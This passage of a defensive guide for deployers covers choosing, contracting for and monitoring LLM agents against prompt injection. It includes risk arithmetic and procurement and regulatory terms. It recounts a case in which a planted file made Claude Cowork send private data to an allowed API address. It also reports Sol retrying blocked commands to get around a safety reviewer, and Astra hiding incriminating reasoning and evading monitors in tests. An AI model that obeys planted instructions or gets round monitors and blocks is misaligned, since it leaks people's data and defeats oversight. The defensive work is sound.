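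Buyers who do get numbers may not know how to interpret them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) is an interview study of seven US local governments. One privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for a statistical measure of accuracy but could not tell whether the answer was good. Buyers would probably have the same difficulty judging an attack success rate of 3%. In another city, a team bought a chatbot without talking to the supplier about the risk of false answers.

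*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to request model, system or data cards whenever they seek bids for a large language model. The memo is about truthfulness and political neutrality, and it mentions red-teaming only as a way to find bias. Agencies can also use the cards to judge other qualities if they say so when inviting bids. They could therefore score resistance to prompt injection, but they don't have to. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

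The memo specifies what agencies must request, but it doesn't show whether anyone reads what they receive. VentureBeat wrote in February 2026 that procurement teams were starting to ask for figures on agent security, without naming any buyers or giving numbers. Advice for buyers is much easier to find than evidence of what they do. For example, Dalhousie University's lecture *Responsible AI by Design* tells buyers to request system cards and evidence of robustness, but it doesn't report how many do.

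### A procedure for choosing

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to sort its correspondence. The agent will read emails and attachments from outside, look up patient records, book appointments and draft replies. The hospital could choose a model as follows:

1. List the untrusted content the agent reads and everything it can do. Here the untrusted content is the outside email. The most dangerous abilities are reading patient records and sending messages, because together they let an attacker steal data.
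2. Find results for the same surface. An email agent has more in common with tests of connectors or tool use than with tests of web browsing. A figure that averages several surfaces is weaker evidence.
3. Match the model version, reasoning setting and safeguards. If the developer tested the model with thinking on and the hospital turns thinking off to save money, the published rate may not apply.
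4. Compare models only on the same set of attacks and with the same number of attempts. In practice this means using figures from one system card or one outside benchmark.
5. Check over-refusal and task performance on the hospital's own work.
6. Treat a missing result as unknown. The hospital can repeat its risk estimate with a pessimistic guess, such as half of all attacks succeeding. If the agent could do no serious harm even then, the missing figure matters little. If it could, the hospital should run a test or pick another model.
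7. Test the complete system before it goes live, with a pass mark set in advance.

The first step is easy to get wrong because data can leave a system through a route that looks safe. In January 2026, PromptArmor found a way to steal files through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with folders on a user's computer. According to VentureBeat, the attacker plants a file that looks like instructions for the agent. Hidden text in the file makes the agent send private data to Anthropic's own API, an address the sandbox allowed. A deployer's list should include every address the agent can reach, even the trusted ones.

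For the third step, tairc's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* recommends a dated configuration record that links the supplier's general documents to the exact service on offer. The hospital's record would list the model's full version name, reasoning setting, system instructions, tools and safeguards. Without this record, staff may not notice that the system they bought differs from the one described in the card.

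The fifth step matters because ordinary emails often contain legitimate instructions. If a patient writes, "Please move my appointment to Tuesday," the agent should do it. A model that treated every instruction in an email as an attack would leave the staff to sort the emails themselves. The hospital could run a few hundred old emails through each candidate and count how many it handles correctly, then plant attacks in some of them and count again.

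A fair comparison requires testing the candidate models under comparable conditions. For example, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models on the researchers' own hardware. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers and put each prompt into the model's own prompt format, where it had one. Otherwise, a model may seem unhelpful just because the prompts were badly formatted.

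System cards can also help a deployer decide how to use the model it has chosen. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that the list of known weaknesses is perhaps the most useful part of a system card, because adopters can choose controls that compensate for them. For example, if a card reports that attackers often succeed through calendar invitations, the hospital could still use the model but block the agent from reading invitations.

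### Why a product's rate may not apply to the API

When a customer uses a developer's own browser agent, the developer's software controls the whole process, including the scans and action checks described earlier. The rate published for the agent with safeguards turned on measures all these parts working together.

A deployer that uses the model through the API has to build much of this itself. Its code fetches the email and passes it to the model. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, such as "send this message to this address", and the deployer's code carries out the request. If that code has no scanner or check on actions, a hijacked model can send the message. VentureBeat therefore advises buyers to get written confirmation of which published figure applies to their integration.

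Even the rate without safeguards is only a starting point for an API deployment. The true rate could be lower if the agent has two simple tools, because an attacker has fewer options than with an agent that controls a whole desktop. It could be higher if a careless system instruction, such as "do whatever the patient's email asks", makes a robust model easy to hijack.

A company that sells a finished assistant built on another developer's model may have added its own filters and instructions or trained the model further. Vought's memo lets federal agencies ask about such additions, and private buyers should ask too.

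### A worked example with two models

Suppose two models took the same test of indirect prompt injection, with the same attacks and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Model A and 3.1% of the time against Model B. The hospital expects 50 malicious emails a month. If each email has the same chance of success as an attack in the test, the expected number of successes per month is

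$$50\times 0.002 = 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50\times 0.031 = 1.55$$

An expected 0.1 successes per month means about one every ten months. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given month is about 10% for Model A and 79% for Model B. Over a year, it is about 70% even for Model A, so a deployer that chooses the more robust model still needs other protection.

The estimate rises if attackers can retry. Suppose the 50 emails come from 50 different attackers, and each can send up to 15. If the test also measured success within 15 attempts, at 2% for Model A and 20% for Model B, the expected number of successful attackers is 1 for Model A and 10 for Model B. The hospital should use these measured rates if it can get them, because the formula for independent attempts would probably overestimate the number of successful attackers, at about 1.5 and 19.

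The benchmark's choice of attacks also matters, because many real attacks are cruder than those selected for a benchmark or are meant for a different kind of agent. If only five of the 50 emails are as effective as the benchmark's attacks and the rest always fail, the expected numbers of successes drop to 0.01 and 0.155.

But model choice helps less against a skilled attacker who has studied the hospital's agent and could do much better than the benchmark against either model. Suppose one of the 50 emails has a 50% chance of succeeding against either model, and the other 49 succeed at the benchmark rates. The expected number of successes is then about 0.6 for Model A and 2.0 for Model B. Model B's figure is about 3.4 times Model A's, compared with 15.5 times in the original estimate.

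So far, a success has meant that the agent followed the planted instruction. Whether this causes harm depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone stops it. The expected number of harmful outcomes is

$$H = N\times p\times a\times (1-h)$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $p$ is the attack success rate, $a$ is the share of successful attacks that the agent's permissions allow to cause harm, and $h$ is the share of those that a human approver catches. Suppose the hospital lets the agent draft messages but not send them, and opens only the record of the patient who wrote. This might leave one successful attack in five able to cause harm, so $a=0.2$. If the person who approves each draft catches 80% of the dangerous ones, $h=0.8$.

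| Assumptions | Model A, per month | Model B, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks at the benchmark rates | 0.1 | 1.55 |
| 50 attackers, up to 15 attempts each | 1 | 10 |
| Five attacks at the benchmark rates, 45 that always fail | 0.01 | 0.155 |
| 49 attacks at the benchmark rates, one with a 50% chance | 0.60 | 2.02 |
| 50 attacks at the benchmark rates, limited permissions | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| The same, with human approval | 0.004 | 0.062 |

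The first four rows count successful attacks or attackers, and the last two count harmful outcomes. Model B with limited permissions and human approval would cause fewer harmful outcomes than Model A with neither, at 0.062 a month compared with at most 0.1.

These controls shrink the difference in harmful outcomes between the models, though the ratio stays the same. With both controls, Model B would cause 0.058 more harmful outcomes a month than Model A, or about 0.7 a year. If each harmful outcome cost the hospital $5,000, the extra risk would cost about $3,500 a year. Model B could then be the reasonable choice if it were much cheaper, sorted more of the mail correctly or ran on the hospital's own servers. If each harmful outcome exposed thousands of patient records and cost $2 million, the extra risk would cost about $1.4 million a year, and the hospital should almost certainly choose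 Model A.

The 80% for human approval is the least reliable number in the example. Someone who approves 300 drafts a day may stop reading them closely. Attackers can also make a harmful action look routine, as GPT-Red did with the flag-football agenda. The attacks that fool the model may also be the most likely to fool the approver, so multiplying the two rates could understate the risk. The hospital could check the 80% figure by planting a few harmless test attacks among the drafts and counting how many its staff catch.

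A less robust model is easiest to justify when the agent reads only trusted material or can't do serious harm. For example, a library agent might only suggest subject headings for a librarian to check. Robustness matters far more when an agent can pay invoices, delete files or send private data without approval.

### Questions for a supplier and terms for a contract

The hospital can get most of the numbers in this estimate from its supplier, if the supplier has them. The table pairs each question with a contract term that would keep the answer useful after the sale.

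| Subject | Question for the supplier | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attacker | Did the attacker adapt to the model's responses, and who wrote the attacks? | A written description of the test, including the model version |
| Attempts | What was the success rate after one attempt and after many, and in how many scenarios? | The same figures for each new version |
| Safeguards | What are the rates with and without safeguards, and which safeguards come with our service? | A list of the safeguards included, and notice before the supplier removes or weakens one |
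| External testers | Who outside the company tried to break it, and who paid them? | Access to the testers' report, in confidence if necessary |
| Changes | Can we stay on one model version, and for how long? | Advance notice of changes, time to retest and a right to leave |
| Testing | May we attack our own deployment? | Written permission to test |
| Incidents | How quickly will you tell us about a successful attack? | A fixed deadline for notice |

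VentureBeat recommends that buyers require two of these points in a request for proposals (a formal invitation to bid): testing with an adaptive attacker, and an attempt by someone outside the supplier's company to break the system. Both are good conditions, but a supplier could meet them with a tiny test, so the buyer also needs to know how many attempts and scenarios the testing included.

Written permission to test matters because a deployer's red-teaming can look like a real attack, and a developer that restricts suspicious accounts might restrict the hospital's halfway through the test. Support terms are also worth reading closely. *Legacy Procurement* describes a city that was struggling to reach its supplier and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

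Many suppliers will need matching terms in their own contracts with the developer. A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model cannot give its customers 30 days' notice of a model change unless the developer gives it at least that much notice. Some companies that build on a model in the EU can request information from its developer, but most buyers depend on what their supplier has negotiated.

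### What public guidance covers

The closest official counterpart to these terms is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

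The clause is strongest on testing, changes and incidents. The government may run automated assessments of a model for safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. "Other factors" seems broad enough to include prompt injection. Contractors must also give notice of model changes. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model, although they may depend on that company for the information they must report.

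Contractors must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until they resolve it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If an agent works in several steps, the system must also provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. A similar record could help the hospital identify which email hijacked the agent.

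None of these accounts of the clause mentions a duty to report an attack success rate, the type of attacker or the number of attempts. Contractors must provide some documentation and testing methods on request, but FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* explains that these relate to the government's "unbiased AI principles". A buyer that copied the clause would get strong rights to test a model and be told about changes, but would still need to ask for robustness figures.

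Local governments can use a contract addendum from the GovAI Coalition, the group behind the FactSheet. It requires suppliers to plan for AI incidents, fix them and let the government monitor and audit the system's performance. According to *Legacy Procurement*, most of the cities interviewed planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more general guidance. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to evaluate the security of their AI systems and manage the risks from outside suppliers, but it doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing AI agents and warned that attackers could hijack them. This was a request for evidence, so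 buyers could not use it as a standard.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre focuses on system design. In December 2025 it warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and it advised organisations to use ordinary software controls to limit what a system can do after an attack succeeds. In the worked example, limiting permissions in this way cut the harm fivefold whichever model the hospital chose. The Centre's advice is useful even when a developer publishes no figures, while the GSA clause is more useful for a buyer with enough bargaining power to demand tests and notice.

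### Buyers that cannot test or negotiate

A dental practice that pays $30 a month for an AI assistant can't negotiate contract terms with its supplier, and it probably employs nobody who could run a red-teaming exercise. Many public bodies seem to face similar limits. *Legacy Procurement* found that cities acquired most AI tools without a formal competition, for example through free subscriptions or purchases below a cost threshold, and then usually accepted the supplier's terms as written. Some cities never chose the tool, because a supplier added AI features to software they already used and made the features hard to turn off.

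Suppliers often refused buyers' requests to complete FactSheets or give basic performance data, and many of those purchases went ahead anyway. But one IT director rejected a product after its supplier called basic performance information proprietary. She could do this because her city required an AI review and she had the authority to say no. A small organisation can adopt a similar rule for its riskiest uses, such as banning agents that handle private data if the supplier publishes no prompt injection test results.

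Small buyers can also share the work. Independent leaderboards already provide some comparisons for free. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that it help governments share their experiences as purchasers. Members could also share a set of test attacks, or one large member could negotiate good terms in a contract that others join. But governments that join an existing contract often can't add their own terms.

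A small test of the model is less useful than it may seem. If each attack in the test has an independent 3.1% chance of succeeding against Model B, the chance that 20 attacks all fail is

$$(1-0.031)^{20}\approx 0.53$$

More than half the time, the buyer would see a clean result and learn very little. With 100 different attacks, Model B would get a clean result only about 4% of the time and Model A about 82% of the time, so the buyer could tell them apart much more reliably. But writing 100 good attacks is a lot of work for a dental practice.

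Testing permissions is far easier. The practice can log in with the assistant's account and try to email a patient record to an outside address. If the mail system blocks that account from sending anything outside the practice, the block applies however an attacker words an instruction. One attempt can show that the block is missing, and a few more can cover the other actions the practice most wants to prevent.

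## How deployers can monitor a model after adopting it

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions, under the same names, in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In the new system card, OpenAI distinguishes the versions only by month of release. If a hospital's IT team had tested Sol in Codex in July and then approved it for staff who use ChatGPT, those staff would have been using a model the team had never tested from 6 August onward.

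### Why a choice goes out of date

API customers can avoid this kind of switch by asking for a dated snapshot, a version of the model that the developer keeps fixed, rather than a general name that moves to newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of API changes, includes names such as "daybreak-red-latest", which presumably move in this way. According to *Backward compatibility*, an unofficial copy of part of OpenAI's API reference, OpenAI expects behaviour to differ between snapshots and doesn't count this as a breaking change. It advises customers to pin a version and write their own tests.

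The safeguards around a model can change even if a deployer pins a snapshot of it. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring its models after launch and adjusts safeguards as needed. For example, the August version of Sol did worse than its predecessor in ChatGPT at avoiding disallowed sexual content, so OpenAI relies on an extra safeguard to keep graphic material from users. If OpenAI later loosened that safeguard, the model's name would stay the same.

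Attackers also learn, and a method that works on one company's agent can be used against others within days. Deployers give attackers new openings when they add tools. If the hospital gives its correspondence agent access to calendars, attackers can plant instructions in invitations, which the original test didn't cover.

Developers also revise the evidence they publish, so a deployer should save a dated copy of every card it relies on. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix. The card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may not describe the version a deployer adopted in July.

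### A routine for retesting

The hospital starts with the configuration record it made when choosing the model, which gives the exact version and settings. It also needs to record how it ran its tests. For attacks spread over several turns, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts with a fresh conversation, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. Changing any of these could affect the attack success rate even if the model stayed the same.

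The same is true of the attacker and the grader. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's panel of judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that an initial grader had flagged in one set of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8. In another set, on Fable 5.1 with a different initial grader, the panel confirmed 93.8%. A deployer that changed graders between versions could easily mistake a difference between graders for a change in the model.

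Someone also has to follow new system cards and change notices. Before retiring an API model, OpenAI emails customers who are actively using it, according to its *Deprecations*. ChatGPT follows a separate timetable. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, with no change to the API. The hospital should have these notices sent to a shared address, because the person who opened the account may have left.

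The most important part of the routine is a private set of attacks written for the hospital's own agent. Each test contains an ordinary task, an email with a planted instruction, and an automatic check for the forbidden action. The hospital should also include legitimate emails, so that it notices if a new version starts refusing normal work. It should keep the set private so that developers can't train on it, and check whether its API contract lets the developer train on the data the hospital sends.

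The hospital reruns the set after every change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards. It should also do so on a schedule, perhaps monthly, because it may not hear about every change.

The set should include attacks that failed as well as those that worked. Suppose the hospital tries 100 attacks that each have a 10% chance of success, and ten succeed. If it keeps only those ten and reruns them on the unchanged model, about one will succeed, and the success rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 10%.

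A fixed set also becomes outdated as attackers find new methods. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest attacking models. The hospital can do something similar on a smaller scale by adding attacks every few months from its own logs, new research and reported incidents. It should report results for the old and new attacks separately, since adding stronger attacks would raise the combined success rate even if the model stayed the same. It should also run the new attacks on the old version of the model while it is still available.

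An attacking program that rewrites its messages after each refusal is worth including even on a small budget, because Franco found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites.

Before switching versions, the hospital can also replay a few hundred old emails with the agent's ability to send messages turned off. OpenAI did this on a much larger scale, simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Replaying ordinary work can reveal problems nobody thought to test for.

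### Choosing what to test and where to set an alarm

Deployers can use published results to decide where to concentrate their tests. For example, a deployer using Claude Mythos 5 for both coding and browsing should devote most of its testing to attacks hidden in web pages, where Anthropic found the model much weaker.

They also show roughly how much robustness can change between versions. GPT-5.5 declined by 3.5 points on OpenAI's connectors test, which a deployer would have missed if its own test could detect only a ten-point change. Later versions can also improve, as the August version of Sol did when it scored a perfect 1.000 on the same test. But OpenAI ran the August card's safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so a deployer that uses more reasoning needs its own result.

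A published attack success rate is a poor threshold for raising an alarm, because the attacks a deployer faces may be much easier or harder to resist than the ones behind that rate. The hospital should instead measure a baseline on the version it adopts and decide how large a rise it can tolerate. At the 50 malicious emails a month assumed in the earlier estimate, a rise in attack success from 2% to 5% would increase expected successful attacks from 1 to 2.5 a month. With limited permissions and human approval, expected harmful outcomes would rise from 0.04 to 0.1 a month, or from about one every two years to one every ten months. If the hospital can't accept that, it needs a test that can detect a rise of three percentage points.

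If any attack gets the agent to take one of the most dangerous actions, such as sending a patient record outside the hospital, staff should hold the upgrade and find out why, regardless of the average result.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the old version's attack success rate is $p_1$ and the new version's is $p_2$. The usual approximation for the number of independent attempts needed on each version is

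$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if nothing had changed, the test would still report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real change of this size four times in five. For a rise from 2% to 5%,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.0196+0.0475)}{0.03^2}\approx 585$$

In 585 attempts on each version, the hospital would expect about 12 successes on the old one and 29 on the new one. With only 100 attempts on each, it would detect the increase in successes about one time in five.

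| Old rate | New rate | Independent attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 30% | 33% | 3,760 |

Repeating one attack many times gives less information than trying many different attacks. If an attack always works or always fails, 15 repeats are no better than one. More generally, if the hospital runs each attack $m$ times, its $n$ attempts are worth only

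$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. Here $\rho$ measures how similar the results of repeats are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the hospital reaches 585 attempts by running 39 attacks 15 times each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Those attempts are worth only $585/8$, or about 73. Repeats are still useful for another purpose, as they can show that a particular attack has gone from working occasionally to working almost every time.

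Using the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of attacks needed, because only those whose outcomes differ between versions count as evidence of a change. If all the attacks that worked on the old version still work, and another 3% of the set start to work, about 260 distinct attacks are enough. If some old attacks stop working while new ones start, the hospital needs more, up to roughly the original 585.

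Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 12 independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false sign of change is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. After an alarm, deployers should therefore first rerun the test with fresh attempts, unless a successful attack was dangerous enough to justify stopping immediately.

### Cisco's proposed thresholds

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the full report of Cisco's study, proposes two rules for deciding when a model needs review. A deployer would hold a new version if the attack success rate rose by more than three percentage points on any of the three most successful attack methods or the three most vulnerable types of content. It would also review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differed by more than 15 points.

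Conley and Chang chose a threshold of three points because the largest margin of error in their single-turn results was 2.11 points. But that margin is for a model's overall rate on 2,006 prompts, and they apply the threshold to individual methods and content types, which have fewer prompts. Suppose a method succeeds 30% of the time and the deployer tests it with 200 independent prompts on each version. Even if the model hasn't changed, the measured rate will rise by more than three points about one time in four. With six such checks per release, false alarms would be common.

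The rule is also too lenient when attacks rarely succeed. A rise from 2% to 5% is exactly three points, so it wouldn't trigger a review, even though successful attacks would be two and a half times as common. A deployer of a robust model would do better to trigger a review when the success rate doubles from its baseline, and to run enough attack attempts to detect the change.

The 15-point rule seems to be more of a judgement call. Under it, eight of Cisco's 15 models need review, including Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't need review, although its multi-turn rate was twice as high. A model that attackers beat half the time in both tests wouldn't need review either. A large gap is a good reason to find out in which kinds of conversation attacks succeed, but a small gap doesn't show that a model is robust.

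Conley and Chang tested models without a deployer's instructions and filters, so a deployer that adopts their rules should measure both rates on its own system. Conley and Chang also recommend publishing a separate rate for each multi-turn strategy, such as role-play, which would help a deployer decide which conversations to test first.

### Watching the agent at work

Tests cover only the attacks the hospital has thought of, so it also needs to monitor the agent in use. To trace a harmful action back to the email that caused it, staff need a log of everything the agent read and did. That includes the source and text of each item, every tool request and its result, any blocked action or human approval, and the model version. The log must connect separate sessions, since a planted instruction can stay in the agent's memory. Because the log will contain patient information, the hospital should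 limit who can read it.

OpenAI automatically monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour. This helps, but OpenAI doesn't know which recipients the hospital has approved or which records a task requires. The model's reasoning can't reliably make up for this, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to in tests. The hospital should therefore base its alerts mainly on actions, such as opening an unrelated patient's record or writing to a new address.

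Blocked actions and the agent's response to them deserve particular attention. In Codex, OpenAI uses a second model, called Auto-review, to check certain commands and block unsafe ones. In OpenAI's tests of how agents responded to a block, Sol at maximum reasoning effort tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra at the same setting never did. A sensible rule would be to pause the agent and alert a person if it tries a blocked action again.

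Some limits should hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, as a block in the mail server does. OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells its agents when to ask for the user's approval, works only if the model follows it. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions, the policy reduced Sol's rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks was about the same with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

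Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 emails a month, 50 of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alerts would be real. The hospital could use this detector to hold suspicious emails until a person has read them, but deleting them automatically would lose about 100 legitimate messages a month.

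### Why a low count can mislead

If the hospital's monitor detects five attacks in a month, there may have been only five, or there may have been 50 and the monitor caught one in ten. The hospital can't tell which from the count alone. A drop in detections after an upgrade is also ambiguous, because attackers may have switched to a method the monitor doesn't recognise.

The hospital can estimate the monitor's detection rate by planting test attacks, just as it can for its human approvers. If the monitor catches 36 of 40 planted attacks, its detection rate is about 90%, so if it then detects five real attacks, there were probably five or six in total. The 90% figure is probably too high, because staff will tend to plant the kinds of attacks they already know about.

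Reading a random sample of unflagged emails is a useful but weak check. If staff read 300 and find no attacks, attacks could still make up as much as about 1% of unflagged emails, or 100 in 10,000, by the same rule used for the clean results in Anthropic's browser test. Staff will learn more by focusing on emails that came just before an unusual action.

Test results can also differ from what live monitoring shows. When OpenAI tested the August version of Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of its messages broke safety rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The test used hard cases that may be rare in practice, but the live monitoring may also have missed some failures. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference, and a deployer should do the same if its test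 results worsen but its logs show no increase in failures.

### Responding to an attack

When staff find a successful attack, they should first turn off the agent's ability to send messages or change records, to prevent further harm. They should then save the logs and search for other sessions in which the agent read the content used in the attack. If the agent has memory, they should also remove anything the attacker planted there, or the attack may resume when they restore the agent's abilities.

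Rolling back to the previous model version helps only if the new version introduced the weakness, which the hospital can check by running the attack on the old version. Rolling back also can't restore a safeguard that the developer has changed.

The supplier will eventually shut down the old version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that OpenAI would shut down the customer's GPT-5 mini snapshot on 10 December 2026. The customer couldn't tell from the notice whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working. A rollback plan therefore needs an end date and a fallback, such as another supplier's model or staff who can sort the mail by hand.

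The hospital should send its supplier or the developer the attack text, the model version and settings, the time, and what the agent did, with patient details removed. A developer can investigate such a report much more easily than a general complaint that the agent misbehaved. The hospital should also add the attack and several rewordings to the private test set, to check whether any fix covers more than the original wording.

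### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, will legally require deployers of high-risk AI systems to do part of this work. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The hospital's correspondence agent probably isn't high-risk if it only sorts mail, books appointments and drafts replies, but it would be if the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

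The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, under an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, so deployers of older systems should take legal advice before replacing it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

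Article 26 requires deployers to:

- monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
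- keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law. For other deployers, the provider is the company that supplies the AI system, which may not have developed the model inside it. A report about a hijacked agent may therefore have to go through the supplier before it reaches the company that can retrain the model.

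Article 26 doesn't require deployers to rerun attacks after an update, and it sets no maximum attack success rate. It bases the monitoring duty on the instructions for use, so if those don't mention prompt injection, a deployer might follow them carefully without looking for it.

Keeping logs may also be difficult. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the EU postponed the duties, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The hospital can check its own logs by asking a staff member to find every email the agent read on a particular day five months ago.
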